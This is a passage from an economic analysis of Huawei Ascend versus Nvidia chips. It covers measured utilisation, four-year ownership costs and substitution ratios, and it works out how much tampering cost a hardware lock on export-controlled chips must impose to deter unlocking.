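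To reach this result, Huawei converted the model to 8-bit integers. The 910C processes these at twice its FP16 rate, which raises its 8-bit peak from 38% to 76% of the H100's FP8 rate. The conversion barely changed the model's scores on 16 benchmarks. For 8-bit work, a buyer whose model stays accurate with integers can therefore count the 910C as twice as fast as its floating-point specification suggests.

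In prefill, the Ascend delivered 90% of the H100's throughput from 76% of its peak compute, a relative utilisation of 1.18. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, which implies absolute utilisation of about 28% for the Ascend and 24% for the H100. The Ascend's higher utilisation doesn't necessarily mean that CANN is better than CUDA, because the 910C has less arithmetic capacity for each unit of memory bandwidth, which makes its arithmetic circuits easier to keep busy. In decode, where bandwidth is the fairer basis for comparison, relative utilisation was 0.94 against SGLang and 0.87 against DeepSeek's test profile.

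Individual kernels ran about as efficiently on Huawei's chips as on Nvidia's. Huawei's attention kernel used 65.4% of peak compute and 84.1% of memory bandwidth, compared with 66.7% and 89.6% for DeepSeek's kernel on an H800. The Ascends, which share a single large network, were faster at sending tokens to experts and combining the results.

### The Ascend 950 in live service

The best evidence on the newest chips dates from December 2026, when DeepSeek released the production code that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Ascends (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026) and published figures from its live service on the 950DT. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that, at full load, each card processed 26,030 prompt tokens a second and a single user received 137.9 tokens a second.

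凤凰网 also gives a prefill rate of 929,600 tokens a second, which includes tokens whose results were already in a cache. The cache covered 97.2% of the input, so the card computed only one token in 36. Comparing this figure with another chip's uncached rate would overstate the 950DT's prefill speed by a factor of 36.

DeepSeek compared the Ascend 950DT with an unnamed rival system. *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that the 950DT reached 33% of the rival's throughput in prefill and 42% in decode. With few users, it produced 332 tokens a second for each, or 94% of the rival's speed, but that is of little help to a buyer who needs bulk computing.

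Revenue figures support these ratios. 中财网's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026) reports revenue of 117.9 yuan per card per hour for the 950DT and 318.1 for the comparison system, a ratio of 37%. If both systems sell tokens at the same price, the lower figure means that each Ascend card produces less, although 中财网 presents it as a cost advantage for Huawei. A ratio of 37% fits the other two ratios if the comparison system devotes about half its cards to prefill, and it implies that 2.7 of the 950DTs replace one card in that system.

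Converting these ratios into relative utilisation requires identifying the rival system, which is probably an Nvidia Blackwell. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the released code supports Blackwell as well as Ascend. *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* (卜) reports that DeepSeek runs decode on groups of 64 to 128 linked cards. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks fall in that range. The following table tests this interpretation with a B300 and, as an alternative, an H200, using the 950DT's announced FP8 rate.

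| If the rival is | Prefill: hardware ratio | Prefill: relative utilisation | Decode: hardware ratio | Decode: relative utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| H200 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The 1.65 looks too good, but the chips' designs may explain it. A B300 needs 625 FP8 operations per byte to stay fully busy, compared with 250 for the 950DT. DeepSeek's requests averaged 98,000 tokens, nearly all of them cached, so its prefill reads many stored results for each new token, and much of the B300's extra arithmetic capacity would sit idle.

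A buyer with similar traffic should therefore use measured throughput instead of peak rates. In the measurements, one rival card does the prefill work of three 950DTs and the decode work of 2.4. Based on specifications, a B300 would do the prefill work of 5.0 and the decode work of 2.0. Software and memory behaviour lower the prefill count but raise the decode count, so no single discount on Huawei's chips would capture both effects.

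Very high kernel figures can overstate how efficiently the whole system runs. 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's tools bring one type of attention calculation to 98.5% of the 950DT's hardware peak and communication to 90–95% of available bandwidth. A card can reach both figures and still spend much of its time on other operations or waiting for requests.

### Why another buyer gets less

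Most of the good results above come from Huawei or from a laboratory working closely with it. For Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei simulated about 10,000 possible model designs on the 910B and chose one that ran fast. Two of the eight best candidates differed only in their number of layers, and the one with 61 trained nearly 15% faster than the one with 66. A buyer with an existing model can't redesign it for the chip without training it again.

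Live traffic also lowers throughput, because real prompts vary in length and users don't arrive in full batches. On the same H800 chips, DeepSeek's live service achieved 51% of its test profile's throughput in prefill and 80% in decode. An Ascend would have some of this loss too, so a fair ratio needs live figures for both chips or test figures for both.

The Nvidia baseline can be equally misleading. Epoch AI cites measurements in which the same type of Blackwell rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. An Ascend chip that matches the slower setup would have about a fifth of the faster one's throughput.

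Yu's study shows what an outside user may face. The machine produced correct results in the end, but only with several performance features turned off:

- Splitting long sequences across chips caused errors when the model processed images.
- A combined kernel for communication between experts failed during start-up.
- Speculative decoding, in which the system guesses upcoming tokens and checks them in one step, made the service less stable.

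Throughput peaked at about four simultaneous request streams and fell when Yu added more. Hardware faults stopped the service often enough that a separate program had to check it every 30 seconds and restart it after a failure. One bug corrupted the model's output without any error message, which is worse than a crash because the user may not notice.

Yu deliberately chose difficult workloads and an early software version, and the throughput measurements are rough. Still, Huawei's own tests, reported by Zuo and colleagues, indicate how much such features help. Speculative decoding raised decode throughput by 6–49%. Splitting each batch in two, so that one half could compute while the other communicated, raised prefill throughput by 23–31%. Without this second technique, the 910C's relative utilisation in prefill would fall from 1.18 to between 0.90 and 0.96.

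DeepSeek's release only partly closes the gap for others. Faisal notes that the code omits the cache storage system, the separation of prefill from decode, and part of the load balancing. Those parts matter a great deal in a service where 97% of the input comes from a cache.

### The cost of porting

A utilisation penalty lasts as long as the buyer uses the chips, and it raises the number of chips needed by the same proportion whatever the size of the fleet. Porting is mostly a one-time cost. It covers the engineers who rewrite and test the software, the time chips sit idle and any training runs that fail. Yu considers engineering the largest cost of ownership, ahead of hardware, but gives no monetary figure.

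This table is an illustration, and its assumptions are judgements. A team of 50 engineers works for a year at $150,000 each, and the whole fleet sits idle for 60 days. Two training runs fail after 15 days each, using all 1,000 chips of the small fleet or 10,000 chips of the large one. Each chip costs $37,000 and lasts four years, so an idle day costs about $25 per chip.

| Cost per chip | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
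|---|---|---|
| Engineers | $7,500 | $75 |
| Idle chips | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Failed runs | $750 | $75 |
| Total | $9,750 | $1,650 |
| Share of a $37,000 card | 26% | 4% |

Engineering costs per chip nearly disappear in a large fleet, but the cost of idle time doesn't, because every additional chip sits idle too. The large buyer can avoid most of the idle time by porting its software on 1,000 chips before the rest arrive, which lowers its total to $165 per chip. If it would have sold the computing, however, the earnings lost to a delay far exceed the cost of wear on the hardware. At the earnings Bernstein's figures imply, a 60-day delay loses about $12,000 per card.

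If DeepSeek's released code covers most of what a small buyer needs, five engineers might finish in six months, which would cost $375 per chip instead of $7,500. AI may reduce the engineering further. *ForgeTrain* had AI build whole training frameworks, and *AscendGYM* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, tests how well AI agents speed up existing Ascend kernels and weighs each speedup against the tokens used. But some of the work recurs. Yu had to lock the software versions together and expects to patch and test again after every update. Keeping ten engineers for the remaining three years would add $4,500 per chip for the small fleet and $45 for the large one.

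The two kinds of cost also affect each other. For a fleet of 100,000 chips, a 1% gain in throughput is worth about $37 million of hardware, or five times the annual cost of the engineering team. For 1,000 chips, the same gain is worth only $370,000. Large buyers therefore have good reason to keep tuning, and will probably end up with a smaller utilisation penalty as well as a lower porting cost per chip. A company that has already moved to Ascend can ignore what it spent on porting when deciding whether to buy more.

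### Utilisation ranges

The ranges below are for a competent buyer who gets the software working. On paper, matching a B300 takes 5.0 of the announced 950DTs by FP8 rate, or 2.0 by bandwidth. The last column divides these numbers by each relative utilisation.

| Work | Hardware measure | Low | Middle | High | 950DTs per B300, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Peak arithmetic | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 12.5, 8.3, 5.0 |
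| Prefill | Peak arithmetic | 0.65 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 7.7, 5.6, 4.2 |
| Decode | Memory bandwidth | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 4.0, 2.4, 2.1 |

**Training.** The low value is the recalculated 15% for Pangu Ultra MoE divided by the assumed Nvidia baseline of 40%. The middle value is the average of that model's reported figures before and after tuning (18.9% and 30%), divided by the same baseline. The high value is capped at 1.0, although Pangu Ultra would support a higher one, because Huawei tuned the system for its own model. That cap is a judgement, and so is applying this evidence to the 950DT, since all of it comes from the 910B. The range leaves out complete failures like R2. A buyer who thinks one is likely would need to add its cost to the porting budget.

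For **prefill**, the high value is Huawei's result for DeepSeek-R1 on the 910C, and the middle value is roughly what remains without the split batches. The low value is DeepSeek's live result on the 950DT, assuming the rival system used H200s. If it used Blackwell chips instead, a buyer with long, mostly cached prompts would need only about three 950DTs per rival card, fewer than the high value implies.

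**Decode.** Huawei's comparison with SGLang gives the high value. The middle value matches DeepSeek's live result if the rival was a Blackwell system, and is close to Huawei's comparison with DeepSeek's H800 test. The low value again assumes the rival used H200s. A buyer with as many faults and disabled features as Yu could do worse, but would have a strong incentive to fix them before ordering thousands of chips.

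## Adding system costs and calculating the cost ratio

The cost of computing on a card includes the card itself, a server, a network, a building and electricity. For the cheapest Ascend, the 950PR, the other items cost more than the card. Including them can raise or lower the substitution ratio, which is the cost per effective FLOP on a domestic accelerator divided by the same cost on the governed chip.

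### The ownership-cost formula

The full cost of useful computing on a chip is

cost per effective FLOP = (card + servers, network and building + electricity and upkeep) ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds used)

The card term is the price the buyer pays, including any tariff. The server and network terms cover everything else in the racks, such as ordinary processors, switches and cables. The building term includes only the building costs for the years the chip occupies it. Upkeep covers repairs and staff, and is set here at 2% of the hardware's price each year.

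Both chips are assumed to last four years and run for 80% of that time, about 28,000 hours. Accountants often use five years, but Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* points out that rental rates fall with each new generation of chips, so most of the revenue comes early. Old chips may keep their value longer in China, where the price of the 910C rose this year.

If both chips run for the same number of hours, the hours cancel and the ratio simplifies to

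substitution ratio = (domestic cost ÷ governed cost) × (chips needed on paper ÷ relative utilisation)

The first bracket compares the four-year cost of one chip of each kind. The second is the number of domestic chips that do the work of one governed chip.

### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's rack

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Twelve of CloudMatrix's 16 racks hold 32 chips each, and the other four hold only switches. The system uses 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip, to send data over fibre, whereas Nvidia connects the chips within its rack with copper.

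Every $100 of an optical module's price therefore adds $1,800 to the cost of each Ascend. Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 H100s in 2022 but never produced it, because the modules made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Peak FP16 rate (PFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | about 1,230 | about 580 |
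| Power (kW) | about 550 | about 135 |
| FP16 operations per joule | 0.5 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Estimated hardware price | $10 million | $5 million |

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives a power draw of 1.87 kW per chip, including the chip's share of the host processor, networking and cooling, or 135 kW for the rack. Patel, Nishball and Xie put CloudMatrix at 4.1 times the rack's power, or about 550 kW. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates 23 MW for 16,000 Ascend 910Cs. Both estimates work out to about 1.44 kW per 910C, though the second may be based on the first.

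Published estimates of the efficiency gap differ slightly. CloudMatrix performs 1.67 times as many operations per second as the Nvidia rack, so at 4.1 times the power it uses about 2.5 times as much energy per operation. TweakTown's *Huawei begins deliveries of CloudMatrix 384 AI clusters in China* gives 3.9 times the power, which fits the 2.3-fold gap in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

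The prices are less certain than the power figures. At September's price, the 384 boards in a CloudMatrix would cost $6.3 million. Adding an assumed $10,000 per chip for the servers and network brings the total to about $10 million. Wing VC puts the Nvidia rack at about $5 million, plus several hundred thousand dollars to connect it to the outside network. An early report, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 Superchip costs up to $70,000*, put the rack at $3 million. Per unit of peak FP16 computing, CloudMatrix would cost about 20% more than the Nvidia rack if the rack costs $5 million, and twice as much if it costs $3 million.

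### What each chip costs over four years

The next table applies the formula to each chip, in US dollars.

| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 16,400 | 11,900 | 37,300 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Servers and network | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Building | 2,900 | 2,900 | 2,900 | 2,700 | 4,200 |
| Electricity | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 5,900 |
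| Upkeep | 2,100 | 1,800 | 4,200 | 3,200 | 5,600 |
| **Total** | **35,400** | **30,600** | **63,400** | **49,700** | **85,700** |

The Ascend prices are Reuters' September figures, and the B300 price is the $40,000 assumed by Epoch AI. The H200 price is a compromise between two estimates. TRG Datacenters' *NVIDIA H200 Price Guide* lists a board of eight at $308,000 to $315,000, or about $39,000 per chip. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* puts the hourly cost of owning an H200 at 54% of a B300's, which suggests a price nearer $22,000. Using the higher price would lower every ratio against the H200 by about a sixth, and using the lower one would raise them by about a fifth.

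The B300's server and network figure of about $30,000 per chip comes from taking the $5 million price of a rack, subtracting $40,000 for each of its 72 chips, and dividing the remainder by 72. The Ascend figures are judgements. The 950DT's is higher than the 910C's because each chip can send 1.0 TB/s into Huawei's newest network, compared with 0.4 TB/s in CloudMatrix. The new systems are more compact, though. According to Lockwood, one with 8,192 chips takes up 160 cabinets, including 32 for communications, which works out to about 51 chips per cabinet, compared with 24 in CloudMatrix.

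The building costs assume $8,000 per kilowatt for a data centre that lasts 16 years, or $2,000 per kilowatt over four years. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* gives a market average of $170 to $200 per kilowatt a month for rented space, or about $8,900 over four years. Using that rent for both chips would change the 950DT's cost ratio to the B300 by only about 1%.

SemiAnalysis' hourly rates provide a check on the Nvidia totals. Its *NVIDIA H200 SXM* puts the cost of owning an H200 at $1.22 an hour for the largest cloud companies, or about $42,700 over four years. For the rack version of the B300, SemiAnalysis gives $2.31 an hour, or about $80,900. The totals in the table are 16% higher for the H200 and 6% higher for the B300, which is reasonable for a buyer without the largest cloud companies' bargaining power.

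### Whether electricity changes the ratio

Industrial electricity in China costs very roughly 6 to 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, depending on the province, and the table uses 8 cents. It takes the B300's power, 2.12 kW, from the rack version and assumes that both 950s draw as much as a 910C, because Huawei's figures for complete 950 systems are not established.

Huawei's poor energy efficiency affects cost less than the CloudMatrix comparison suggests. Electricity makes up 6% of the four-year cost of a 950DT and 7% of a B300's. Because these shares are similar, doubling the price of electricity lowers the 950DT's cost ratio to the B300 by less than 1%. For the cheaper 910C and 950PR, electricity is 11–13% of the total, and doubling its price raises their ratios to the B300 by about 4% and 6%.

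Some local governments in China subsidise power for data centres that use domestic chips. If a subsidy halved the power bill for Ascends but not for Nvidia chips, the cost ratio would fall by 3% for the 950DT and by about 6% for the other two. The subsidy would help Huawei's customers, but much less than a modest discount on the card would.

Matching one B300 in training takes 8.3 of the 950DT cards at middle utilisation. These cards cost $311,000 and use about $33,000 of electricity over four years, compared with $5,900 of electricity for the B300.

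Efficiency would matter far more to a buyer who could not get enough power at any price. A 100 MW site can hold about 69,000 950DTs or 47,000 B300s, but the B300s would do between five and six times as much training. Patel and colleagues argue that chips, not power, are the limit in China, which has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid. DeepSeek's plans fit that view. Its 160,000 950DTs would draw about 230 MW, while the B300s needed for the same decode work would draw about 145 MW. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that the target for the whole site is a gigawatt, and that the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

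### One comparison line by line

Comparing training on a 950DT with training on a B300 shows how the terms combine. The B300's FP16 peak is 2.5 PFLOP/s. We assume the 950DT's is 0.5 PFLOP/s, half its FP8 rate.

| | 950DT | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year cost | $63,400 | $85,700 |
| Peak FP16 rate | 0.5 PFLOP/s | 2.5 PFLOP/s |
| Utilisation | 24% | 40% |
| Effective rate | 0.12 PFLOP/s | 1.0 PFLOP/s |
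| Operations in 28,000 hours | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Cost per 10^18 effective FLOPs | $5.24 | $0.85 |

The 24% utilisation is the Nvidia baseline of 40% multiplied by 0.6, the middle value for relative utilisation in training. Dividing $5.24 by $0.85 gives a substitution ratio of 6.2. A training run the size of Pangu Ultra's, at about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, would cost roughly $9 million on B300s and $58 million on 950DTs.

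### Substitution ratios for each chip and workload

The table below repeats the calculation for the other cases. Each cell gives the ratio at the middle relative utilisation, followed by the range from the highest relative utilisation to the lowest. A ratio of 2 means that the domestic chip costs twice as much for the same useful work.

| Domestic chip | Governed chip | Training | Prefill | Decode |
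|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | B300 | 2.3 (1.4–3.4) | 1.5 (1.1–2.1) | 1.2 (1.1–2.1) |
| 950PR | B300 | 3.0 (1.8–4.5) | 2.0 (1.5–2.7) | 2.1 (1.9–3.6) |
| 950DT | B300 | 6.2 (3.7–9.2) | 4.1 (3.1–5.7) | 1.7 (1.6–3.0) |
| 910C | H200 | 1.6 (0.9–2.3) | 1.0 (0.8–1.4) | 1.3 (1.1–2.1) |
| 950PR | H200 | 2.0 (1.2–3.0) | 1.4 (1.0–1.9) | 2.2 (1.9–3.7) |
| 950DT | H200 | 4.2 (2.5–6.3) | 2.8 (2.1–3.9) | 1.8 (1.6–3.1) |

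The training ratios use FP16 rates, the prefill ratios use 8-bit rates (integer for the 910C), and the decode ratios use memory bandwidth. For a buyer who trains in FP8 on the Nvidia chip, the 910C's training ratios would double, because the 910C has to do that work in FP16 and the buyer would need twice as many chips. The 950s' ratios would stay about the same.

The 950PR's training figures are the most speculative in the table because Huawei doesn't market the chip for training. It has the same announced memory bandwidth as the 910B, on which Huawei apparently trained Pangu Ultra, but a buyer would probably need a more expensive network than the table allows for.

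The calculations for both 950s use announced rates. With the reduced grade of processor in Huawei's Atlas products, the training and prefill ratios are about 24% higher. These higher ratios probably already apply to the 950PR.

The 950DT is Huawei's most advanced chip, but training a model on it is very expensive at current prices. It compares much better in decode, where its costly memory is useful. DeepSeek seems to be buying it for that reason. TechNode reports that the company intends to use its 950DTs for inference and currently has no plans to train on them.

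Measurements from DeepSeek's live service provide an alternative to the prefill substitution ratio of 4.1. If the rival system in DeepSeek's comparison used B300s, each B300 did the prefill work of three 950DTs and the decode work of 2.4. A 950DT costs 0.74 times as much as a B300, so the substitution ratios would be 2.2 for prefill and 1.8 for decode. For a buyer whose prompts are similarly long and mostly cached, 2.2 is a better prefill ratio than 4.1.

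These ratios can go out of date within months because software improves on both sides. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports 2,400 tokens a second per 910C in decode, at an average of 50 milliseconds per token. Two months earlier, Zuo and colleagues had reported 1,943 tokens a second. Against the same H100 result, the newer figure implies a relative utilisation of 1.16, which would make the 910C slightly cheaper than an H200 for decode.

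Nvidia's results also improved. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that when a DeepSeek model ran on the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, output per megawatt rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second in about six weeks, entirely through better software. Comparing a new Ascend result with an old Nvidia one can therefore change the cost ratio more than any electricity subsidy.

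### Domestic supply in order of cost

Buyers may still choose the 950DT, even though the 910C's ratios look much more favourable, because supply of the 910C is limited. The table ranks Huawei's four sources of chips by card price per H100-equivalent, using Epoch AI's estimates of 2026 volumes.

| Source | H100-equivalents in 2026 | Card price per H100-equivalent | Four-year cost per H100-equivalent | Four-year cost per TB/s of bandwidth |
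|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 330,000 | $21,600 | $46,600 | $11,100 |
| 950PR, no HBM | 380,000 | $23,600 | $60,600 | $19,100 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 120,000 | $73,800 | $125,500 | $15,900 |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 40,000 | $85,900 | $138,500 | $17,500 |
| B300, for comparison | – | $15,800 | $33,900 | $10,700 |

The last 950DT row uses the marginal price of about $43,000 for a 96 GB card instead of the September quote. The 950PR's card price would be $29,300 per H100-equivalent at the Atlas 350's reduced rate.

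Adding system costs narrows the relative cost gap between Huawei's cheap and expensive chips, because a cheap chip needs almost as much server hardware, building space and power as an expensive one. The 950DT's card price per H100-equivalent is 3.4 times the 910C's, but its four-year cost is only 2.7 times as high.

The first two sources provide about four fifths of the computing, and the card price roughly triples for the rest. A buyer who can get only a 950DT faces that higher price, even though most of Huawei's output is much cheaper. The order changes for a buyer who needs memory bandwidth, with the 950PR becoming the most expensive source and the 910C costing only slightly more per TB/s than a B300.

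The 910C may be cheap partly because its chip-to-chip links are less than half as fast as the 950DT's. Its low price will probably last only as long as the stock of older memory.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows which estimates are worth improving. It starts from the ratio of 4.1 for the 950DT against the B300 in prefill and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Values tested | Resulting ratio |
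|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Decode; training | 1.7–6.2 |
| Relative utilisation in prefill | 1.2 to 0.65 | 3.1–5.7 |
| Price of a 950DT | $16,000 to $50,000 | 2.6–5.0 |
| Life of a 950DT, with the B300 at four years | Five to three years | 3.4–5.2 |
| Servers and network for a 950DT | $10,000 to $33,000 | 3.8–5.4 |
| Peak rates | Announced FP8; reduced-grade FP8; FP4 | 4.1–5.5 |
| Price of a B300 | $50,000 to $30,000 | 3.6–4.7 |
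| Servers and network for a B300 | $35,000 to $20,000 | 3.9–4.7 |
| Porting cost per 950DT | $0 to $9,750 | 4.1–4.7 |
| Power per 950DT | 1.0 to 2.0 kW | 4.0–4.3 |
| Electricity price for both chips | 4 to 12 cents per kWh | 4.1 |

The type of work affects the cost ratio most, and a buyer usually knows what work it will run. Utilisation and the price of a 950DT have the next largest effects, and outsiders know much less about these. The $16,000 figure is the unit price implied by the estimate of DeepSeek's order, and $50,000 is what an additional card would cost if Huawei had to buy memory at the broker's higher price. A buyer could remove most of the remaining uncertainty with a firm quote and a month of tests on its own model.

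Bernstein's figures imply that a Huawei cluster costs about $70,000 per card, which leaves $33,000 for the servers, network and everything else except the card. If that is right, the cost ratio is 5.4. The table starts from $15,000 because the Bernstein figure is so uncertain.

The table does not include chip yield, although it features heavily in debates about Huawei. Doubling the cost of the 950DT's processor silicon would raise the ratio by only about 1%, even if Huawei passed the whole increase on to buyers.

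Within a plausible range for legal sales, the governed chip's price affects the ratio less than the domestic chip's price does. Mistakenly using the street price of smuggled chips would reverse the result: at $425,000 for a B300 and its share of a server, the ratio falls to 0.75, making Huawei's chip look cheaper.

### Why the result differs from Epoch AI's

Epoch AI found that the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much performance per dollar as the 950DT, and the same bandwidth per dollar. The prefill figure of 4.1 is close to 3.4 because several large changes mostly cancel out.

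| Change, applied in order | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's comparison of card prices | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Raise the 950DT's price from $20,000 to $37,300 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Compare arithmetic in FP8 instead of FP4 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Add servers, network, building, power and upkeep | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Allow for relative utilisation | 4.1 | 1.7 |

The higher price nearly doubles both gaps. For a buyer who can run prefill in FP4, the move to FP8 does not apply and the ratio would be 5.5. System costs then favour Huawei, because the B300 needs $30,000 of servers and network and the 950DT is assumed to need $15,000. If both needed $30,000, the final prefill ratio would be about 5.2.

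In decode, the same changes turn Epoch AI's tie into a cost disadvantage of about 70% for the 950DT.

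## From the cost ratio to the tampering cost a governed chip must impose

A buyer who unlocks a governed B300 for decode avoids the 70% higher cost of using 950DTs, and can afford to spend up to that difference on tampering. The substitution ratio can therefore be converted into a break-even tampering cost per chip, at which tampering and buying domestic accelerators are equally expensive.

### The break-even inequality

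Suppose a buyer wants N unlocked chips, and tampering destroys a share q of the chips the buyer works on. The buyer then has to start with N ÷ (1 − q) chips. Each of those costs the buyer V, the chip's value if left alone, plus m, the cost of working on it, whether or not the work succeeds. Developing a method costs K, which the buyer pays once. In total, tampering costs

K + N × (V + m) ÷ (1 − q)

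The alternative is to buy R domestic chips for each governed chip, at a cost of C each, or N × R × C in all. Dividing both totals by N shows when buying domestic is no dearer:

K ÷ N + (V + m) ÷ (1 − q) ≥ R × C

Some of these terms need care:

- **R** is the number of chips needed on paper divided by relative utilisation. If an unlocked chip runs 10% slower than before, R falls by 10%.
- **C** is the cost of the next domestic chip the buyer could obtain, which may exceed the list price.
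- **V** is the purchase price for a new buyer. For an owner, it is the chip's resale price or the value of the permitted work it could still do.
- **m** includes labour, equipment time and the earnings lost while the chip is out of use. It also includes lost support. Nvidia provides no service for B300 systems diverted to China, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China*, and would presumably treat unlocked chips the same way.
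- **q** assumes that a destroyed chip has no scrap value.

Subtracting V from both sides separates the lock from the chip market:

K ÷ N + (m + q × V) ÷ (1 − q) ≥ R × C − V

The left side is the total cost of tampering per unlocked chip, including the chips destroyed in the process. The right side is the break-even tampering cost, which has no terms that depend on the lock, so an analyst can estimate it before anyone has designed a lock.

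### Break-even on card prices

The simplest version uses card prices and published specifications. A B300 costs about $40,000 and a 950DT $37,255. In FP4, 6.75 of the 950DTs match one B300, so

6.75 × $37,255 − $40,000 = about $211,000

By memory bandwidth, two 950DTs are enough:

2 × $37,255 − $40,000 = about $35,000

The same lock on the same chip must therefore impose six times as much tampering cost on one buyer as on another. The table repeats the calculation for the H200, priced at $30,000 as in the previous section, and for the cheaper 950PR, priced at $11,900. The H200 has no FP4 circuits, so the FP4 column uses its FP8 rate.

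| Governed chip | Domestic chip | FP4 rate | FP8 rate | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 950DT | $211,000 | $146,000 | $35,000 |
| B300 | 950PR | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| H200 | 950DT | $7,000 | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| H200 | 950PR | −$18,000 | −$6,000 | $6,000 |

Each buyer's break-even is the lowest one among the domestic chips that buyer could obtain. For a buyer who can get 950PRs for FP4 prefill, the break-even is a fifth of that for a buyer who can get only 950DTs.

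A result near zero means that domestic chips do the work for about the same money, so even a weak lock would make tampering not worth the expense. It also means that the governed chip offers buyers little advantage over a domestic one. If the result is negative, a new buyer would choose the domestic chip even if the imported one had no lock, and the imported chip's seller has little leverage over what that buyer does.

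Results near zero are also unreliable, because they are small differences between large numbers. The bandwidth break-even against a B300 is exactly zero if a 950DT costs the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed, but $35,000 at September's quote. A 1% error in R × C changes the break-even by ρ ÷ (ρ − 1) per cent, where ρ is the ratio of R × C to the governed chip's cost. That is 1.2% when ρ is 6 and 11% when ρ is 1.1.

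Chinese street prices are no guide to V. EconoTimes reported a university tender for H200s without a lock at $65,200 each. Using that price would cut the FP8 result against the 950DT from $45,000 to $9,000.

### Adding the governed chip's system costs

An unlocked chip still needs a server, a network, a building and electricity. If S is the cost of these over the chip's life, the inequality becomes

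K ÷ N + (V + m) ÷ (1 − q) + S ≥ R × C

where C now includes the domestic chip's system costs as well. S is outside the bracket because only the chips that survive tampering need servers.

For a B300, S is $45,700 over four years, including $30,000 for servers and the network. A US price gives a rough check on the previous section's estimate of $70,000 for the card and its share of the servers and network. The Standard reports that a server with eight B300s costs about $550,000 in the United States, or $69,000 per chip, although the estimate also covers equipment outside the server.

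The break-even is now the full cost of the domestic chips minus the full cost of the governed chip. This equals the governed chip's full cost multiplied by one less than the substitution ratio. For decode on 950DTs, 2.35 chips at $63,400 each cost $149,000. Subtracting $85,700 for the B300 leaves about $63,000. The table gives the result for each case at the middle value of relative utilisation.

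| Domestic chip | Governed chip | Training | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | B300 | $110,000 | $45,000 | $18,000 |
| 950PR | B300 | $169,000 | $84,000 | $94,000 |
| 950DT | B300 | $443,000 | $267,000 | $63,000 |
| 910C | H200 | $28,000 | $2,000 | $13,000 |
| 950PR | H200 | $51,000 | $18,000 | $58,000 |
| 950DT | H200 | $159,000 | $90,000 | $40,000 |

Most of these figures are higher than those based on card prices because they allow for Huawei's lower utilisation and for the server space and power that every extra domestic chip needs. The ranges are wide. For decode on 950DTs instead of a B300, the break-even runs from $48,000 at the highest relative utilisation to $168,000 at the lowest. For prefill on 910Cs instead of an H200, it runs from −$11,000 to $22,000, so although the table gives $2,000, the true value could easily be negative.

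An owner's break-even is higher than a new buyer's. If a B300's operating licence has lapsed and the chip has no resale value, V is zero and the decode figure rises from $63,000 to $103,000. If the $30,000 of servers and network already bought for the chip would also stand idle, the figure rises to $133,000.

### How much destroyed chips add

A tamper-responsive chip, which disables itself when it detects an attack, adds to the buyer's costs even if the work on each chip is cheap. If K and m were both zero, the destroyed chips would be the only cost. For a new buyer of B300s whose alternative is the 950DT, that cost alone would reach the break-even if 61% of the chips were lost for decode, 87% for prefill or 92% for training.

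Lower failure rates still add to the cost of tampering. If one chip in three fails, the buyer loses one B300 for every two unlocked, which adds $20,000 to the cost of each unlocked chip. The lock then has to impose only $43,000 in other costs on the decode buyer.

This deterrent depends on the chip having some value when left alone. If V is zero because the licence has lapsed, the owner loses only the wasted work when a chip disables itself. An authority that stops renewing licences therefore weakens the threat of self-destruction just when the owner has most reason to tamper. The owner still ends up with fewer working chips, which matters if replacements are hard to get.

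### A method that works on every chip

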